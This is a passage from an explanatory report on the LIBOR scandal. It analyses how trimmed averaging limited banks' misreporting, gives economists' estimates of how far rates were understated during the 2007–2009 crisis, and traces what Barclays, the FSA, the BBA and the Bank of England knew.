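| Highest five report 3.90% | 7.19 | 6.125 | 5 |
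| Highest five report 3.40% | 22.81 | 12.375 | 5 |
| All sixteen understate by 25 basis points | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With up to four liars, the damage has a limit that doesn't depend on how large the lies are. Write the honest figures in order as $x_1$ to $x_{16}$, and let the $k$ highest banks all report something very low, where $k$ is no more than four. The trimmed mean falls by

$$\frac{(x_{13-k} + \dots + x_{12}) - (x_{5-k} + \dots + x_4)}{8}$$

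The first bracket contains the figures that drop out of the average, and the second contains the ones that replace them. All of these figures come from honest banks. One liar lowers the average by $(4.11 - 4.03)/8 = 0.01$ percentage points, or one basis point.

Under this formula, the banks with the highest honest submissions could lower LIBOR the most. A bank whose honest submission was among the four lowest could not lower it, because the calculation already discarded its figure. If all sixteen banks would honestly have submitted the same rate, up to four liars together could not have moved LIBOR, because the calculation would have discarded their false figures. A small group of liars could therefore do more damage when honest banks disagreed more.

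Once five banks underreport together, trimming no longer limits how far they can move LIBOR. The calculation discards four of their figures but counts the fifth, and LIBOR falls by one basis point for every eight that this figure falls. The five banks in the table therefore move the trimmed mean twice as far when they report 3.40% as when they report 3.90%. If twelve banks lie together, all eight figures in the average are theirs and they can choose the rate.

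### What trimming made worse

No method of averaging helps if every bank is wrong by the same amount, as in the last row of the table. The banks' ranking doesn't change, so the calculation still discards the same eight.

A biased broker could produce an error of this kind without any bank intending it. If one broker's emails persuaded all sixteen submitters to shift their figures by one basis point in the same direction, LIBOR would move by one basis point. That is as much as the highest bank in the example could move it alone, however false its submission. An investigator looking for outliers would find nothing, because the submissions would all have shifted together.

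Trimming can even make matters worse, because it discards honest banks' figures when most of the panel is dishonest. Suppose the true costs are the same as before, but the twelve lowest banks understate by 25 basis points and the four highest tell the truth. The calculation discards all four honest figures, so LIBOR falls by the full 25 basis points. A plain average would have fallen by 18.75. If Barclays' employees were right about their competitors, this is roughly what happened to Barclays in the crisis, when its three-month dollar submission was usually among the four highest or tied with them. The submission was lower than its own staff thought accurate, but it may still have been closer to the truth than the figures that were averaged.

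The trimming rule drops the submissions furthest from the others as likely errors, but distance is a poor sign of error when the banks have a common reason to be wrong.

In *LIBOR Games*, Stenfors (2012) studied how much trimming would deter banks that expected each other to lie. His model has a panel of four banks with the same true borrowing cost, and the calculation drops the highest and lowest reports. Each bank is equally likely to hold derivatives that gain from a higher LIBOR, gain from a lower one, or are unaffected, and no bank knows what the others hold. A bank can report the true cost or a figure that is a fixed amount above or below it.

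If a bank expects the other three to be honest, lying is pointless, because the calculation will discard its figure. But a bank that would gain from a high rate knows that, on average, one of the other three would too. If both overstate, one of the two false figures survives. Lying is therefore profitable, and every bank with derivatives at stake reasons the same way.

On these assumptions, a bank that overstates by 10 basis points can expect LIBOR to be about 3.3 basis points too high. If one other bank agrees to do the same, the expected error rises to about 7.2 basis points. Stenfors stresses that banks can distort the rate without an agreement, although an agreement makes the distortion larger.

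Over many days these errors would tend to cancel out in his model, because banks are as likely to want a low rate as a high one. They stop cancelling out when he adds a reward for submitting less than the panel average, which represents banks' wish to look creditworthy. Banks with no derivatives at stake then report low figures too. If the reward is large enough, even banks that would profit from a high LIBOR report low figures, and the rate falls by the full amount of the understatement.

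The model is very simple, and a real panel had more than four banks with different borrowing costs. In one respect it also somewhat understates the protection trimming gave, because it drops only one figure at each end. But it shows that this protection depended on what banks believed about each other. By late 2007, Barclays' submitters plainly did not expect the rest of the panel to be honest.

### How far banks could have moved the real rates

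Real submissions were bunched on some days and scattered on others. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) used the actual three-month submissions for 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest submission to equal the highest, recalculated the benchmark, and recorded how far it moved. They then did the same with the lowest two submissions and the lowest three.

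One of their examples is the Australian dollar panel on 29 June 2012, which had seven banks:

$$3.90,\ 3.99,\ 4.00,\ 4.00,\ 4.01,\ 4.02,\ 4.03$$

With so few banks, the calculation dropped only the highest and lowest figures, which gave a LIBOR of 4.004%. If the bank that reported 3.90% had reported 4.03% instead, the calculation would have dropped 3.99% and counted the other bank's 4.03%. LIBOR would have been 4.012%, or 0.8 basis points higher.

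Eisl and colleagues repeated this for dollar LIBOR and EURIBOR, and compared the trimmed mean with other ways of combining the same submissions. These are the average movements in basis points:

| Benchmark (banks in June 2012) | Banks misreporting | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7) | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
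| US dollar LIBOR (18) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| US dollar LIBOR (18) | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| EURIBOR (43) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| EURIBOR (43) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

A single bank could thus have moved dollar LIBOR by almost half a basis point on an average day, despite the trimming. That would have mattered to banks with large derivatives positions. Deutsche Bank, according to Eisl and colleagues, calculated that in September 2008 it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point of change.

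These figures estimate what banks could have done, not what they did. They assume that a bank at one end of the panel would jump to the other. The Barclays submitters usually moved by one or two basis points, and a bank in the middle of the ranking had less to gain from moving further. On the other hand, Eisl and colleagues never let a false figure exceed the highest one a bank had actually submitted. This cap makes no difference when the calculation discards every false figure, but it makes the plain average look safer than it would be, because a single bank could have moved that average as far as the error check allowed. The cap also understates what three banks could do on the Australian panel, where the trimming was too light to remove all three.

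The rates became much easier to move over the period these averages cover. Three banks acting together could have moved dollar LIBOR by only 0.16 basis points before July 2007, but by 2.15 from then until June 2012. For EURIBOR the figure rose from 0.12 to 0.74. The trimming rule stayed the same throughout, but banks' submissions spread out in the crisis. Around the failure of Lehman Brothers, the highest and lowest dollar submissions were more than 100 basis points apart. Trimming therefore protected the rates best in the calm years, when submissions were close together, and much less when banks' finances were in doubt, which was also when banks had the strongest reason to lowball.

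### Would a median or a larger panel have been safer?

Using the median instead of the trimmed mean would have cut one bank's influence on dollar LIBOR by about 40%, and on EURIBOR by about half. In the evenly spaced example, one false submission moves both measures equally. But real submissions tended to cluster in the middle, so shifting the median by one bank would usually have moved it to the same figure or one very close to it.

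But the median made things worse on the Australian panel when three banks misreported. On 29 June 2012, the median of the seven submissions was 4.00%, and one bank had submitted 4.03%. If the three lowest banks had also reported 4.03%, four of the seven figures would have been 4.03%, and so would the median. A minority of banks cannot push the median outside the range of the honest submissions, however much they lie, but on a panel of seven, three liars can push it to the top of that range and four can set it wherever they like.

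Eisl and colleagues also tried setting the rate by drawing one submission at random from those left after trimming, reasoning that banks would find the result harder to predict. On average, a single bank could move this rate about as far as it could move the trimmed mean, and the effect varied much more from day to day.

Panel size mattered more than the choice between a median and a trimmed mean. One bank had less than half as much influence on EURIBOR as on dollar LIBOR, and less than a sixth as much as on Australian dollar LIBOR, even though EURIBOR submissions covered a slightly wider range. Traders had to recruit more people to move EURIBOR, which probably helps explain why Barclays' requests to other banks were mostly about the euro.

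Changing the formula would have been easy, but Eisl and colleagues doubted that LIBOR could simply have added banks. Each LIBOR bank reported its own borrowing cost, so adding banks with different credit ratings and cash needs would have spread the honest answers further apart. EURIBOR could have a large panel because its banks all estimated the same thing, the rate for a hypothetical prime bank. LIBOR's administrator would probably have had to change the question before it could safely add banks.

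## How large was the distortion, and how was it measured?

Most economists who have tried to measure the distortion conclude that three-month dollar LIBOR was too low during the financial crisis. Their estimates for the months after Lehman Brothers failed are mostly between 10 and 30 basis points, but one comparison gives more than 90. On a $1 billion swap, an error of 25 basis points for one quarter would have cost the party receiving LIBOR $625,000.

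The estimates vary because nobody observed the correct rate. On many mornings a bank had no actual borrowing that economists could now compare with its submission. Barclays' records show how far some of its submissions were from its borrowing costs, but much less is public about most other banks. Economists have had to estimate the missing costs from other prices or from assumptions about what honest submissions would have looked like.

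### The price of default insurance

In September 2007, a newsletter from the research arm of the broker ICAP reported that LIBOR looked low. Hou and Skeie think this may have been the first public report, and they note that the newsletter attributed the low rate to thin trading and slow-moving submissions, not manipulation. The Wall Street Journal brought the question to a wider audience in 2008. Carrick Mollenkamp reported bankers' doubts about the rate on 16 April, and on 29 May he and Mark Whitehouse compared banks' submissions with their credit default swap spreads.

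Suppose that a lender makes a bank an unsecured loan and also buys insurance against its default. The lender now bears hardly any risk, so after paying for the insurance it should earn about as much as on a risk-free loan. In a market without frictions, as Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, explains, this means that

$$\text{borrowing cost} \approx \text{risk-free rate} + \text{credit default swap spread}$$

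If the risk-free rate is 2.00% and insuring a bank's debt costs 0.80% a year, the bank should pay about 2.80% to borrow. A submission of 2.60% would look 20 basis points too low. The Journal found that several banks' submissions had risen less than the cost of insuring their debt. It suggested that the banks were understating their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak, but acknowledged that its analysis didn't prove it.

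The most heavily traded insurance covers five years, while LIBOR loans lasted a year at most. To deal with this mismatch, King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, used every available contract to estimate the daily cost of insuring a bank for exactly the length of the loan. They still found that submissions were a poor guide to how risky each bank was. On a given day, the correlation across banks between submissions and insurance prices averaged less than 0.15. One-year insurance prices also varied about five times as much between banks, relative to their average, as one-year submissions minus the risk-free rate did.

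Lenders almost certainly knew these prices, since eleven of the fourteen dealers that handled most of the insurance market were on the LIBOR panel.

But insurance prices are a poor guide to how large the misreporting was. Some of these prices came from dealers' models rather than trades. They also leave out what a lender charges for parting with its cash when cash is scarce. In a crisis, this charge can be larger than the charge for default risk, and it raises every bank's borrowing costs at once.

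### Other borrowing rates

Another way to check LIBOR is to compare it with what banks paid, or offered to pay, for similar loans. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery did this for 2007–2009. One of their two main sources was the Term Auction Facility, through which the Federal Reserve auctioned loans to banks during the crisis, mostly for 28 days. These loans required collateral, so a bank that bid 3% would have had trouble justifying a LIBOR submission that said it could borrow without collateral at 2.8%. The comparison is imperfect because a bank might have bid more for a loan it could secure with assets private lenders no longer wanted.

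The other source was Fedwire, the payment system that American banks use for large transfers. If Bank A sends Bank B $100 million and receives $100.25 million thirty days later, the two payments look like a one-month loan at 3%. Kuo and his co-authors used an algorithm to search for such pairs. It can mistake other payments for loans, and it yields no rates when banks aren't lending. After Lehman failed, the inferred interest rates varied much more and longer loans became rarer. The banks still able to borrow were probably not typical of the panel.

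Accounts of their results differ. According to Youle, a 2012 version of the paper put LIBOR 10–30 basis points below the comparison rates just after the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman, with no statistically detectable gap at other times. Romero (2018), in *Leaving LIBOR*, an article in a Federal Reserve magazine, describes a later draft in which LIBOR was "consistently" 20–30 basis points too low. The two accounts give a similar gap after Lehman's failure but differ on whether LIBOR was roughly right for most of the period.

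LIBOR also diverged from the rate on Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits held outside the United States. LIBOR was supposed to reflect the rate at which banks offered to lend, so it should have been slightly higher than the rate dealers bid for deposits. Before August 2007, banks' submissions were 6–12 basis points above the Eurodollar bid rate. LIBOR then fell below it and generally stayed 10–40 basis points lower until the late summer of 2011. The gap briefly reached about 200 basis points after Lehman's failure. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, shows this gap using a Eurodollar rate from brokers' quotes.

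The gap was much smaller when LIBOR was compared with the New York Funding Rate, which ICAP launched in June 2008. This rate also came from a survey of banks, but ICAP asked what a representative bank would pay and published the answers without the banks' names, so a bank couldn't make itself look healthier by answering low. In the few months before Lehman failed, LIBOR averaged no more than 1.5 basis points below this rate. The gap then widened and lasted at least a year.

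Both comparisons suggest that LIBOR was too low in late 2008, but they differ on the summer before and on the size of the error. Neither can be treated as the true rate, because the New York rate was itself a survey, though of a wider range of lenders than LIBOR, and Eurodollar quotes came from brokers in a market that was also under strain.

### Suspicious patterns in the submissions

Rosa Abrantes-Metz and several co-authors looked for signs of misreporting in the submissions. In one study, they applied a statistical test that economists had developed to detect cartels and found suspicious patterns. They also ranked the banks by the rates they submitted and by the price of insurance against their default. Riskier banks should have submitted higher rates, but the two rankings showed no positive relationship.

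In another study, they compared the digits in LIBOR submissions with Benford's law, which says that low leading digits are more common than high ones in many large collections of numbers, and found them highly irregular. But dollar LIBOR averaged 5.36% in the six months before August 2007 and barely moved, so some digits would have been far more common than the law predicts even if every bank had been honest. Hou and Skeie point out more generally that such patterns can appear without manipulation, and that manipulation need not produce them.

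Connan Snider and Thomas Youle designed a more specific test for banks trying to move LIBOR for trading profit. Suppose the fourth-lowest submission among the other fifteen banks is 4.27%. A bank that wants a low LIBOR can lower the rate by an eighth of a basis point for every basis point it takes off its own submission, until that submission reaches 4.27%. If it goes any lower, the calculation discards its submission, so the bank misreports by more without lowering LIBOR any further. If banks are trying to move the rate, their submissions should therefore bunch at this cut-off.

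Snider and Youle estimated how many submissions would land there by chance, using a statistical model that predicts each bank's submission from the whole panel's past submissions. The model allows submissions from similar banks, such as the American ones, to move together over time, but it does not include any tendency for banks to follow whichever competitor is fourth lowest that day.

They found strong evidence of extra bunching at the cut-off, and the bunching continued after the worst of the crisis. Youle argues that a result this strong is hard to explain by a few traders sending occasional emails. A wish to look creditworthy wouldn't obviously explain the bunching either, since outsiders had no reason to care whether a bank was just above or just below the fourth-lowest submission.

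The test can detect distortions of a basis point or less, which would be too small to show up in a comparison with another interest rate, but it doesn't measure how far LIBOR moved. Rounding could also explain some of the bunching. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge found that frightened banks report in coarse steps. When they do, several will often submit the same figure, and that figure will sometimes be the cut-off.

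### Estimating both motives at once

Bonaldi tried to measure signalling and exposure together, using only the banks' submissions. In his model, each panel bank learns its own borrowing cost in the morning, doesn't know what the others will submit, and chooses the submission that maximizes

$$E\left[\,\underbrace{\alpha_i L}_{\text{exposure}} + \underbrace{v_i\,(L - r_i)}_{\text{signalling}} - \underbrace{\gamma\,(c_i - r_i)^2}_{\text{cost of misreporting}}\,\right]$$

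Here $L$ is the published LIBOR, $r_i$ is the bank's submission and $c_i$ is its true borrowing cost. The number $\alpha_i$ is positive if the bank's contracts gain when LIBOR rises and negative if they lose. The signalling term grows as the bank's submission falls further below LIBOR, because the bank then looks healthier than its competitors. The last term is the risk that the bank is caught and suffers a penalty or damage to its reputation. Doubling the size of a lie quadruples this term, so small lies carry little risk.

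The best submission for the bank is then

$$r_i = c_i - v_i + \beta_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i + v_i}{8}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability that the submission will be one of the eight that count, and $\alpha_i$ and $v_i$ are now measured relative to the cost of misreporting. In one of Bonaldi's simulations, $v_i$ is 30 basis points and $\beta_i$ is 10. If the bank's submission has no chance of counting, it reports 30 basis points less than its true cost. If its submission is certain to count, it reports only 20 less, because it also wants to hold LIBOR up.

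Bonaldi didn't observe each bank's cost, $c_i$, so he relied on differences between banks. He divided the cost into a market rate common to all the banks that morning and a part specific to each bank. In the model, a 10 basis point rise in the market rate raises every submission by 10 basis points, so he could remove the market rate by subtracting the panel's average from each submission. From the resulting differences, he could work out how each bank compared with the others from day to day, and how likely a submission at any given distance from the average was to count toward LIBOR.

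Signalling lowers all of a bank's submissions by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they are spread out. Exposure has more effect on days when the submission is likely to count, so it moves the middle of the distribution more than the ends and pulls the mean away from the median. Bonaldi assumed that the mean and median of each bank's own costs were equal, which let him attribute any difference between the mean and median of its submissions to exposure.

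To measure signalling, he had to make the stronger assumption that all panel banks had the same average borrowing cost over each period of several months. One bank's costs could swing more than another's, but no bank could have persistently cheaper funding. If a bank still submitted lower rates on average after he adjusted for its exposure, he attributed the difference to signalling.

Suppose that three banks, after this correction, submit averages of 4.30%, 4.20% and 4.10%. If their true average costs were equal, Bank B understated by 10 basis points more than Bank A, and Bank C by 20 more. We can't tell from the submissions whether Bank A was honest. Bonaldi's method assumes that the bank with the weakest signalling motive, here Bank A, had none, which would put the true cost at 4.30% and the average understatement at 10 basis points. If Bank A had understated by 15 basis points, the true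 cost would be 4.45% and the average understatement would be 25 basis points. His estimate is therefore a lower bound, provided that the banks' average costs were equal. But if Bank C could borrow 20 basis points more cheaply than Bank A, and Bank B 10 more cheaply, all three might have been honest.

### What Bonaldi found

Bonaldi applied the model to three-month dollar submissions from September 2007 to December 2010. His estimate of the honest rate exceeded the published rate every day. The gap reached 30 basis points on 24 September 2008, nine days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. For the rest of that year, it averaged 25 basis points according to his summary, but 22 according to his detailed results.

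He also tried a version that let banks have different average costs. To do this, he had to assume that all the banks had the same signalling motive and use an outside rate for the market's borrowing cost. The table compares the results in basis points. The last two columns show the average misreporting due to signalling when he used the New York Funding Rate or the Eurodollar rate.

| Period | LIBOR below honest rate (main model) | Signalling, New York rate | Signalling, Eurodollar rate |
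|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 to mid-March 2008 | 2 | not available | 5.4 |
| Mid-March to mid-September 2008 | 2 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Mid-September to December 2008 | 22 | 14.6 | 92.7 |
| February to December 2009 | 7 | 0.1 | 29.4 |
| 2010 | 8 | 2.1 | 11.1 |

In both versions, signalling was by far the larger motive after Lehman's failure. In the second version, misreporting due to exposure averaged only 5 to 7 basis points in that period. With the New York rate, though, exposure was slightly the larger motive in 2009 and 2010. The size of the signalling estimate also depends heavily on the outside rate, a problem Bonaldi designed the main model to avoid.

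The main model's estimates for individual banks raise doubts about the equal-cost assumption. For late 2008, Bonaldi estimates that signalling lowered JP Morgan's submissions by at least 47 basis points and HBOS's by at least 6. JP Morgan had been strong enough to take over Bear Stearns that March, while HBOS failed in October. If JP Morgan could borrow more cheaply than other banks, the model would attribute the difference to dishonesty. Bonaldi acknowledges that the model tends to assign stronger signalling motives to banks with lower submissions.

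Bonaldi's lower-bound estimate for Barclays is zero through the end of 2008, even though its managers were ordering lower submissions for much of that time. To construct the lower bound, Bonaldi set one bank's signalling to zero, and he used Barclays because its submissions were so high compared with other banks'.

Bonaldi's estimates for Société Générale fit the bank's known conduct better. The bank joined the dollar panel in 2009, and its managers were ordering lower submissions from May 2010. Bonaldi estimates that signalling lowered its submissions by 26 basis points in 2010, the largest such effect on the panel. But he also estimates that exposure raised them by 20 basis points, and the model may not have separated the two effects reliably, because they are large and nearly cancel.

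Bonaldi's best evidence for the main model is that its estimates roughly agree with rates he didn't use to estimate it. From June 2008, his estimate of the honest rate was between the New York and Eurodollar rates on 85% of days. His signalling estimates also rose when default insurance became more expensive, as one would expect if banks were trying to hide their weakness. However, this relationship came mostly from changes over time. After he allowed for differences between periods and between banks, it was weaker and no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

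### False figures or scarce cash?

Official researchers were less suspicious in 2008. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge at the Bank for International Settlements agreed that the gaps between LIBOR and similar rates were unusually large, but thought that differences in rate design, credit quality and liquidity could explain them without manipulation. Taylor and Williams (2008), in *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market*, found that LIBOR was still highly correlated with comparable rates, despite persistent differences. The correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because a benchmark that is always 20 basis points too low still rises and falls with the true rate.

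Misreporting is hard to measure because banks were also holding on to cash during the crisis in case they suddenly needed it. If that raised every bank's borrowing costs, honest submissions might have moved together and seemed insensitive to the price of insurance against each bank's default.

King and Lewis tried to separate these effects with data on 17 banks and five loan lengths between August 2007 and June 2013. They divided the difference between each submission and the risk-free rate into three parts:

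$$\text{liquidity premium} + (\text{sensitivity} \times \text{default insurance price}) + \text{misreporting}$$

King and Lewis assumed that the liquidity premium was the same for every bank borrowing for the same length of time, since they were all competing for the same cash. Credit risk could then account for differences between banks. For three-month loans, they estimated that liquidity added an average of 31 basis points and credit risk added 18, while misreporting lowered submissions by 5. Liquidity therefore explained most of the rise in interbank rates over the whole period, but not all of the strange behaviour of the submissions. When they left misreporting out of the model, credit risk appeared to have almost no effect on what banks paid to borrow, which is implausible in a banking crisis.

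They estimate that the understatement peaked at 25–30 basis points, close to Bonaldi's figure, but in early 2009 instead of September 2008. The timing may partly reflect their model, in which misreporting grows with the differences between banks' insurance prices. These prices were near their peak in early 2009.

King and Lewis also included a motive that Bonaldi left out, the fear of standing out in either direction. A UBS trader said that a submission in the "middle of the pack" would avoid criticism for being too high or too low. King and Lewis estimated that banks behaved as if differing from the panel was much worse for them than lying. The fear of standing out fits the instructions at Barclays better than a simple wish to look safer than everyone else does.

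Scarce cash alone also doesn't easily explain LIBOR's behaviour after the press reports. Cheun and Raskin at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that three-month dollar LIBOR rose 17 basis points in the two days around the Journal's April article, its largest two-day increase since August 2007. Borrowing costs may have risen for other reasons that week. But if even half the increase came from banks correcting their submissions, LIBOR had been off by more than the 2 basis points that Bonaldi estimates for the period. His method can't detect an understatement that all the banks share, so it could easily have missed this kind of error.

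### How much was due to trading positions?

The studies broadly agree that banks understated their borrowing costs after Lehman's failure, but they disagree about how much the banks' trading positions mattered. Snider and Youle found signs of widespread manipulation to profit from those positions. When Bonaldi removed banks' incentive to look creditworthy from his model, leaving only their trading positions, the modelled LIBOR was at most 8 basis points too low and at times 4 too high. He concludes that studies of trading positions alone missed the main cause of the distortion.

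His conclusion applies to steady misreporting, because his model gives each bank one exposure for a whole period of up to a year. If Barclays' traders asked for a low rate one week and a high one the next, much of the effect would cancel out in his estimates. He also assumes that submissions followed the bank's overall position rather than individual traders' wishes, and that banks didn't collude. Misreporting for profit could also cancel out across the panel. For late 2008, for example, he estimates that exposure raised Barclays' submissions by 5 basis points and lowered those of the Japanese bank Norinchukin by almost 15.

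Signalling is therefore the better explanation for why LIBOR stayed too low for months, while trading positions could explain many small movements in both directions. Bonaldi found almost no distortion from September 2005 to September 2007, when LIBOR averaged only 0.6 basis points below his estimate, although Barclays' traders were making requests throughout. But King and Lewis cite an estimate by Gandhi and co-authors that panel banks gained $33 billion from position-driven manipulation between 2001 and 2010. These findings may both be right, because so many contracts used LIBOR that banks could have profited from movements too small or too brief to show up in Bonaldi's averages.

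## What did supervisors know, and why did they not stop it?

No public body was responsible for LIBOR during the financial crisis. The BBA ran it and also represented the panel banks as their trade association. British law did not treat submitting rates or administering the benchmark as a "regulated activity". But the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated the banks, and its general principles required them to observe proper standards of market conduct. It later fined Barclays for breaking those principles, so it already had some power over false submissions.

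The FSA had also foreseen part of the problem. In an October 2002 newsletter, it cited collusion between banks to move LIBOR to benefit a futures position as a possible example of market abuse. It was doubtful whether the market abuse rules covered such collusion, according to the FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013), a review of what the regulator's staff had known about lowballing. The Bank of England heard from money market traders every day, but it did not supervise individual banks at the time.

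### Warnings inside Barclays

The Financial Services Authority found that Compliance, the department that was supposed to keep Barclays' investment bank within the rules, mishandled all three of its opportunities to intervene.

In September 2007, a senior manager warned a colleague that submitters should not know the derivatives traders' positions. The colleague emailed Compliance to ask about the bank's legal obligations, and mentioned that the following Monday was particularly important because the three-month futures contracts would settle on that day's rate. Compliance agreed to draft a policy, but then decided that submitters were not at risk of learning the bank's overall exposure and that no barrier was needed. Compliance didn't question the submitters, who could have told it that traders were already asking them for favours. Two weeks later, a trader told a submitter that his desk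 was "rooting for a high LIBOR tomorrow".

In December 2007, Barclays' compliance department learned of the submitter's complaint that the panel was contributing false rates. It phoned the FSA on 6 December, but said only that other banks' dollar submissions looked low and that Barclays' own were within a reasonable range. It did not mention that managers were overruling the submitter. The compliance officer then told senior management that the FSA considered Barclays' approach sensible, and suggested continuing with it. The FSA supervisor made no formal note of the call and replied with the 2002 newsletter, which covered manipulation for profit but not lowballing.

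Compliance's last opportunity came in October 2008, after a telephone call between Barclays and the Bank of England.

Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. The FSA asked three managers to say who had been responsible for controls on the money markets desk. Each gave a different answer, and none accepted that the job had been his.

### What the authorities heard

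By then the suspicion was common among money-market traders. The Bank of England circulated their comments in market updates, some of which went to senior FSA staff. In an update on 2 October 2007, it reported that several contacts thought banks were keeping dollar LIBOR low. According to another, on 4 December, banks did this because they were afraid of being revealed as outliers. At a November meeting of a Bank of England liaison group, several members said that LIBOR had been below the rates at which banks were actually lending. A BBA representative there described the association's quality controls, and the Bank published the minutes on its website.

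Barclays told supervisors some of the truth in its routine calls about funding. On 27 March 2008, a manager told the FSA that everyone, including Barclays, was going to keep their heads down and not stick out. An FSA employee summarized the call in an email to the chairman, the chief executive and many others, but left out this remark. On 17 April, the same manager said that Barclays was arguably "guilty of being part of the pack" and described it as "not clean clean, but clean in principle". The summary omitted this too. The FSA's auditors later judged these two calls the clearest signs the FSA had received that a particular bank was lowballing.

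Barclays also misled the FSA. On 5 March 2008, the regulator asked what the bank was paying for funds. A submitter intended to say that it was paying 20 basis points above LIBOR for one-year money, but a manager told him to leave the figure at zero. Barclays then told the FSA it was paying exactly LIBOR. A supervisor who compared the bank's reported borrowing costs with the benchmark would have found no gap.

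On 1 April 2008, a bank outside the panel told the FSA that LIBOR was 25 to 30 basis points below the rates the bank could obtain, and suggested investigating whether the panel banks were profiting from this. The supervisor who received the complaint did not raise it with colleagues until 21 April. One colleague wrote that the implications of a challenge to LIBOR's fairness were "massive", but the FSA's lawyers advised that the FSA did not regulate the BBA. On 2 May, the FSA told the bank to take the matter up with the BBA.

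Barclays was more open with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In a call on 11 April 2008, a Barclays employee told a New York Fed analyst that the bank was not posting an honest LIBOR because doing so would draw unwanted attention. The New York Fed made the call public in 2012.

On 1 June, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, emailed Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, recommendations for making LIBOR more credible. He proposed a larger dollar panel, checks by the banks' auditors, and fewer loan lengths. He also suggested choosing at random which banks' submissions would count each day, to reduce the incentive to misreport. The Bank of England passed the ideas to the BBA. King told members of parliament in 2012 that New York had not alerted him to any wrongdoing. The FSA's auditors found no evidence that the FSA ever received the email.

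### The British Bankers' Association investigates its members

The BBA brought forward its annual review of LIBOR on 16 April 2008, the day the Wall Street Journal reported bankers' doubts about the rate. Its spokesman said the BBA could ask a bank to leave the panel for misreporting, but he did not expect this to happen. The BBA also wrote to the panel banks, reminding them that it was unacceptable to lower a submission to avoid bad press.

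On 28 April, a BBA representative told the FSA that the banks did not want to "rock the markets" with substantial changes to LIBOR. The FSA wanted a tougher review. At a meeting on 22 May, it told the BBA that some banks had submitted rates that did not reflect their cost of funding. It also said the BBA needed a way to detect several banks submitting false rates together. An FSA official noted after the meeting that the BBA might have to expel a bank to make its threat credible.

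In its consultation paper of 10 June 2008, the BBA stated that panel banks were continuing to submit rates in line with the definition. It acknowledged that a high submission could carry a stigma and invited suggestions for how to reduce the stigma. An FSA employee who had read a draft complained that the BBA did not even mention the possibility that most panel banks were submitting rates below their real funding costs.

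When the BBA asked the panel banks whether their submissions were honest, Barclays' response came from the manager who had been telling submitters to lower their figures. He did not mention this to the BBA. The BBA accepted the banks' answers and reported in August that all of them were confident in their submissions and that it would continue to publish the submissions under each bank's name.

The FSA's auditors found no evidence that it had told the BBA what Barclays and other firms had said about low submissions. That information might have led to closer scrutiny, although the auditors acknowledged that confidentiality might have prevented the FSA from sharing it.

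The BBA expelled no banks. In December 2008, it announced new oversight committees and a disciplinary procedure. FSA staff were "reasonably impressed" with these proposals, though they asked the BBA to remove a reference to the FSA. In July 2009, the BBA circulated terms that required banks to audit their submission processes. Barclays signed these terms without changing its controls.

### The call between Paul Tucker and Bob Diamond

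On 29 October 2008, Paul Tucker, then head of markets at the Bank of England, spoke by phone to Bob Diamond, the head of Barclays' investment bank. The British government had just rescued several of Barclays' competitors, and Barclays was trying to raise money privately to avoid needing a rescue itself. Its high LIBOR submissions were making people wonder whether it would succeed.

Barclays published Diamond's note of the call in July 2012. According to the note, Tucker said senior figures in Whitehall (the British civil service and ministers) had been asking why Barclays was always near the top of the LIBOR panel. He added that he was certain Barclays did not need advice, but that its submissions did not always need to be as high as they had been.

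The two men gave evidence that month to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose inquiry led to *Fixing LIBOR* (2012). Diamond said he had taken Tucker's remark as a warning that people in government might think Barclays was unable to fund itself. He said he had not understood it as an instruction to lower the submissions, and had not passed one on. Tucker said the end of Diamond's note gave the wrong impression. He said he had wanted Barclays' senior managers to make sure their money markets desk was not signalling distress by paying too much for funds, and he denied that ministers had asked him to get Barclays to lower its submissions.

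But Jerry del Missier, a senior executive who reported to Diamond, testified that he thought Diamond was relaying an instruction from the Bank of England, and that he passed it on. Barclays' submitters believed the instruction came from the Bank. The Financial Services Authority concluded that Tucker had given no such instruction, and that someone had misunderstood or miscommunicated the conversation as it went down the chain of command.

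Tucker's account is consistent with an honest LIBOR. If Barclays had been bidding more than it needed to for loans, it could have bid less, and its true borrowing cost would have fallen along with its submission. But the message reached the submitter as an order to submit lower rates. He could not make the bank's loans cheaper by the next morning in the middle of a panic, so he could obey only by misreporting.

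One submitter wrote the same day, copying Compliance, that he would be "breaking the BBA rules" until senior management withdrew the instruction. A compliance officer replied on 3 November that Barclays should keep submitting the rate "where we see it", and promised to raise the matter with senior management. He never did, because he thought his email would be enough. On 6 November, a senior manager repeated the instruction to the submitters. Market conditions soon made the instruction irrelevant, but Barclays did not tell the FSA about the episode for another year.

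### Did the authorities want lower rates?

Some former submitters and their supporters claim that the authorities encouraged lowballing and later punished banks for it. In 2017, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a recording from 29 October 2008 in which a Barclays manager told a submitter that the bank was under very serious pressure from the British government and the Bank of England to lower its rates. The submitter objected that this would put its submissions below a realistic level. The Bank of England responded that LIBOR had not been regulated at the time.

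The recording is good evidence of what the submitter heard, but the FSA had already accepted that submitters believed they were following the Bank's orders. The manager was repeating a message that had passed through several people, so the recording can't establish what Tucker said to Diamond or what Whitehall officials had said to Tucker.

Even if the Bank of England asked for lower submissions that day, its request cannot explain most of the lowballing at Barclays, because managers had already been lowering submissions for more than a year in response to press coverage. In the spring of 2008, the FSA had pressed the BBA for more accurate submissions, which at that point meant higher ones.

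### Why the FSA did not act on what it had

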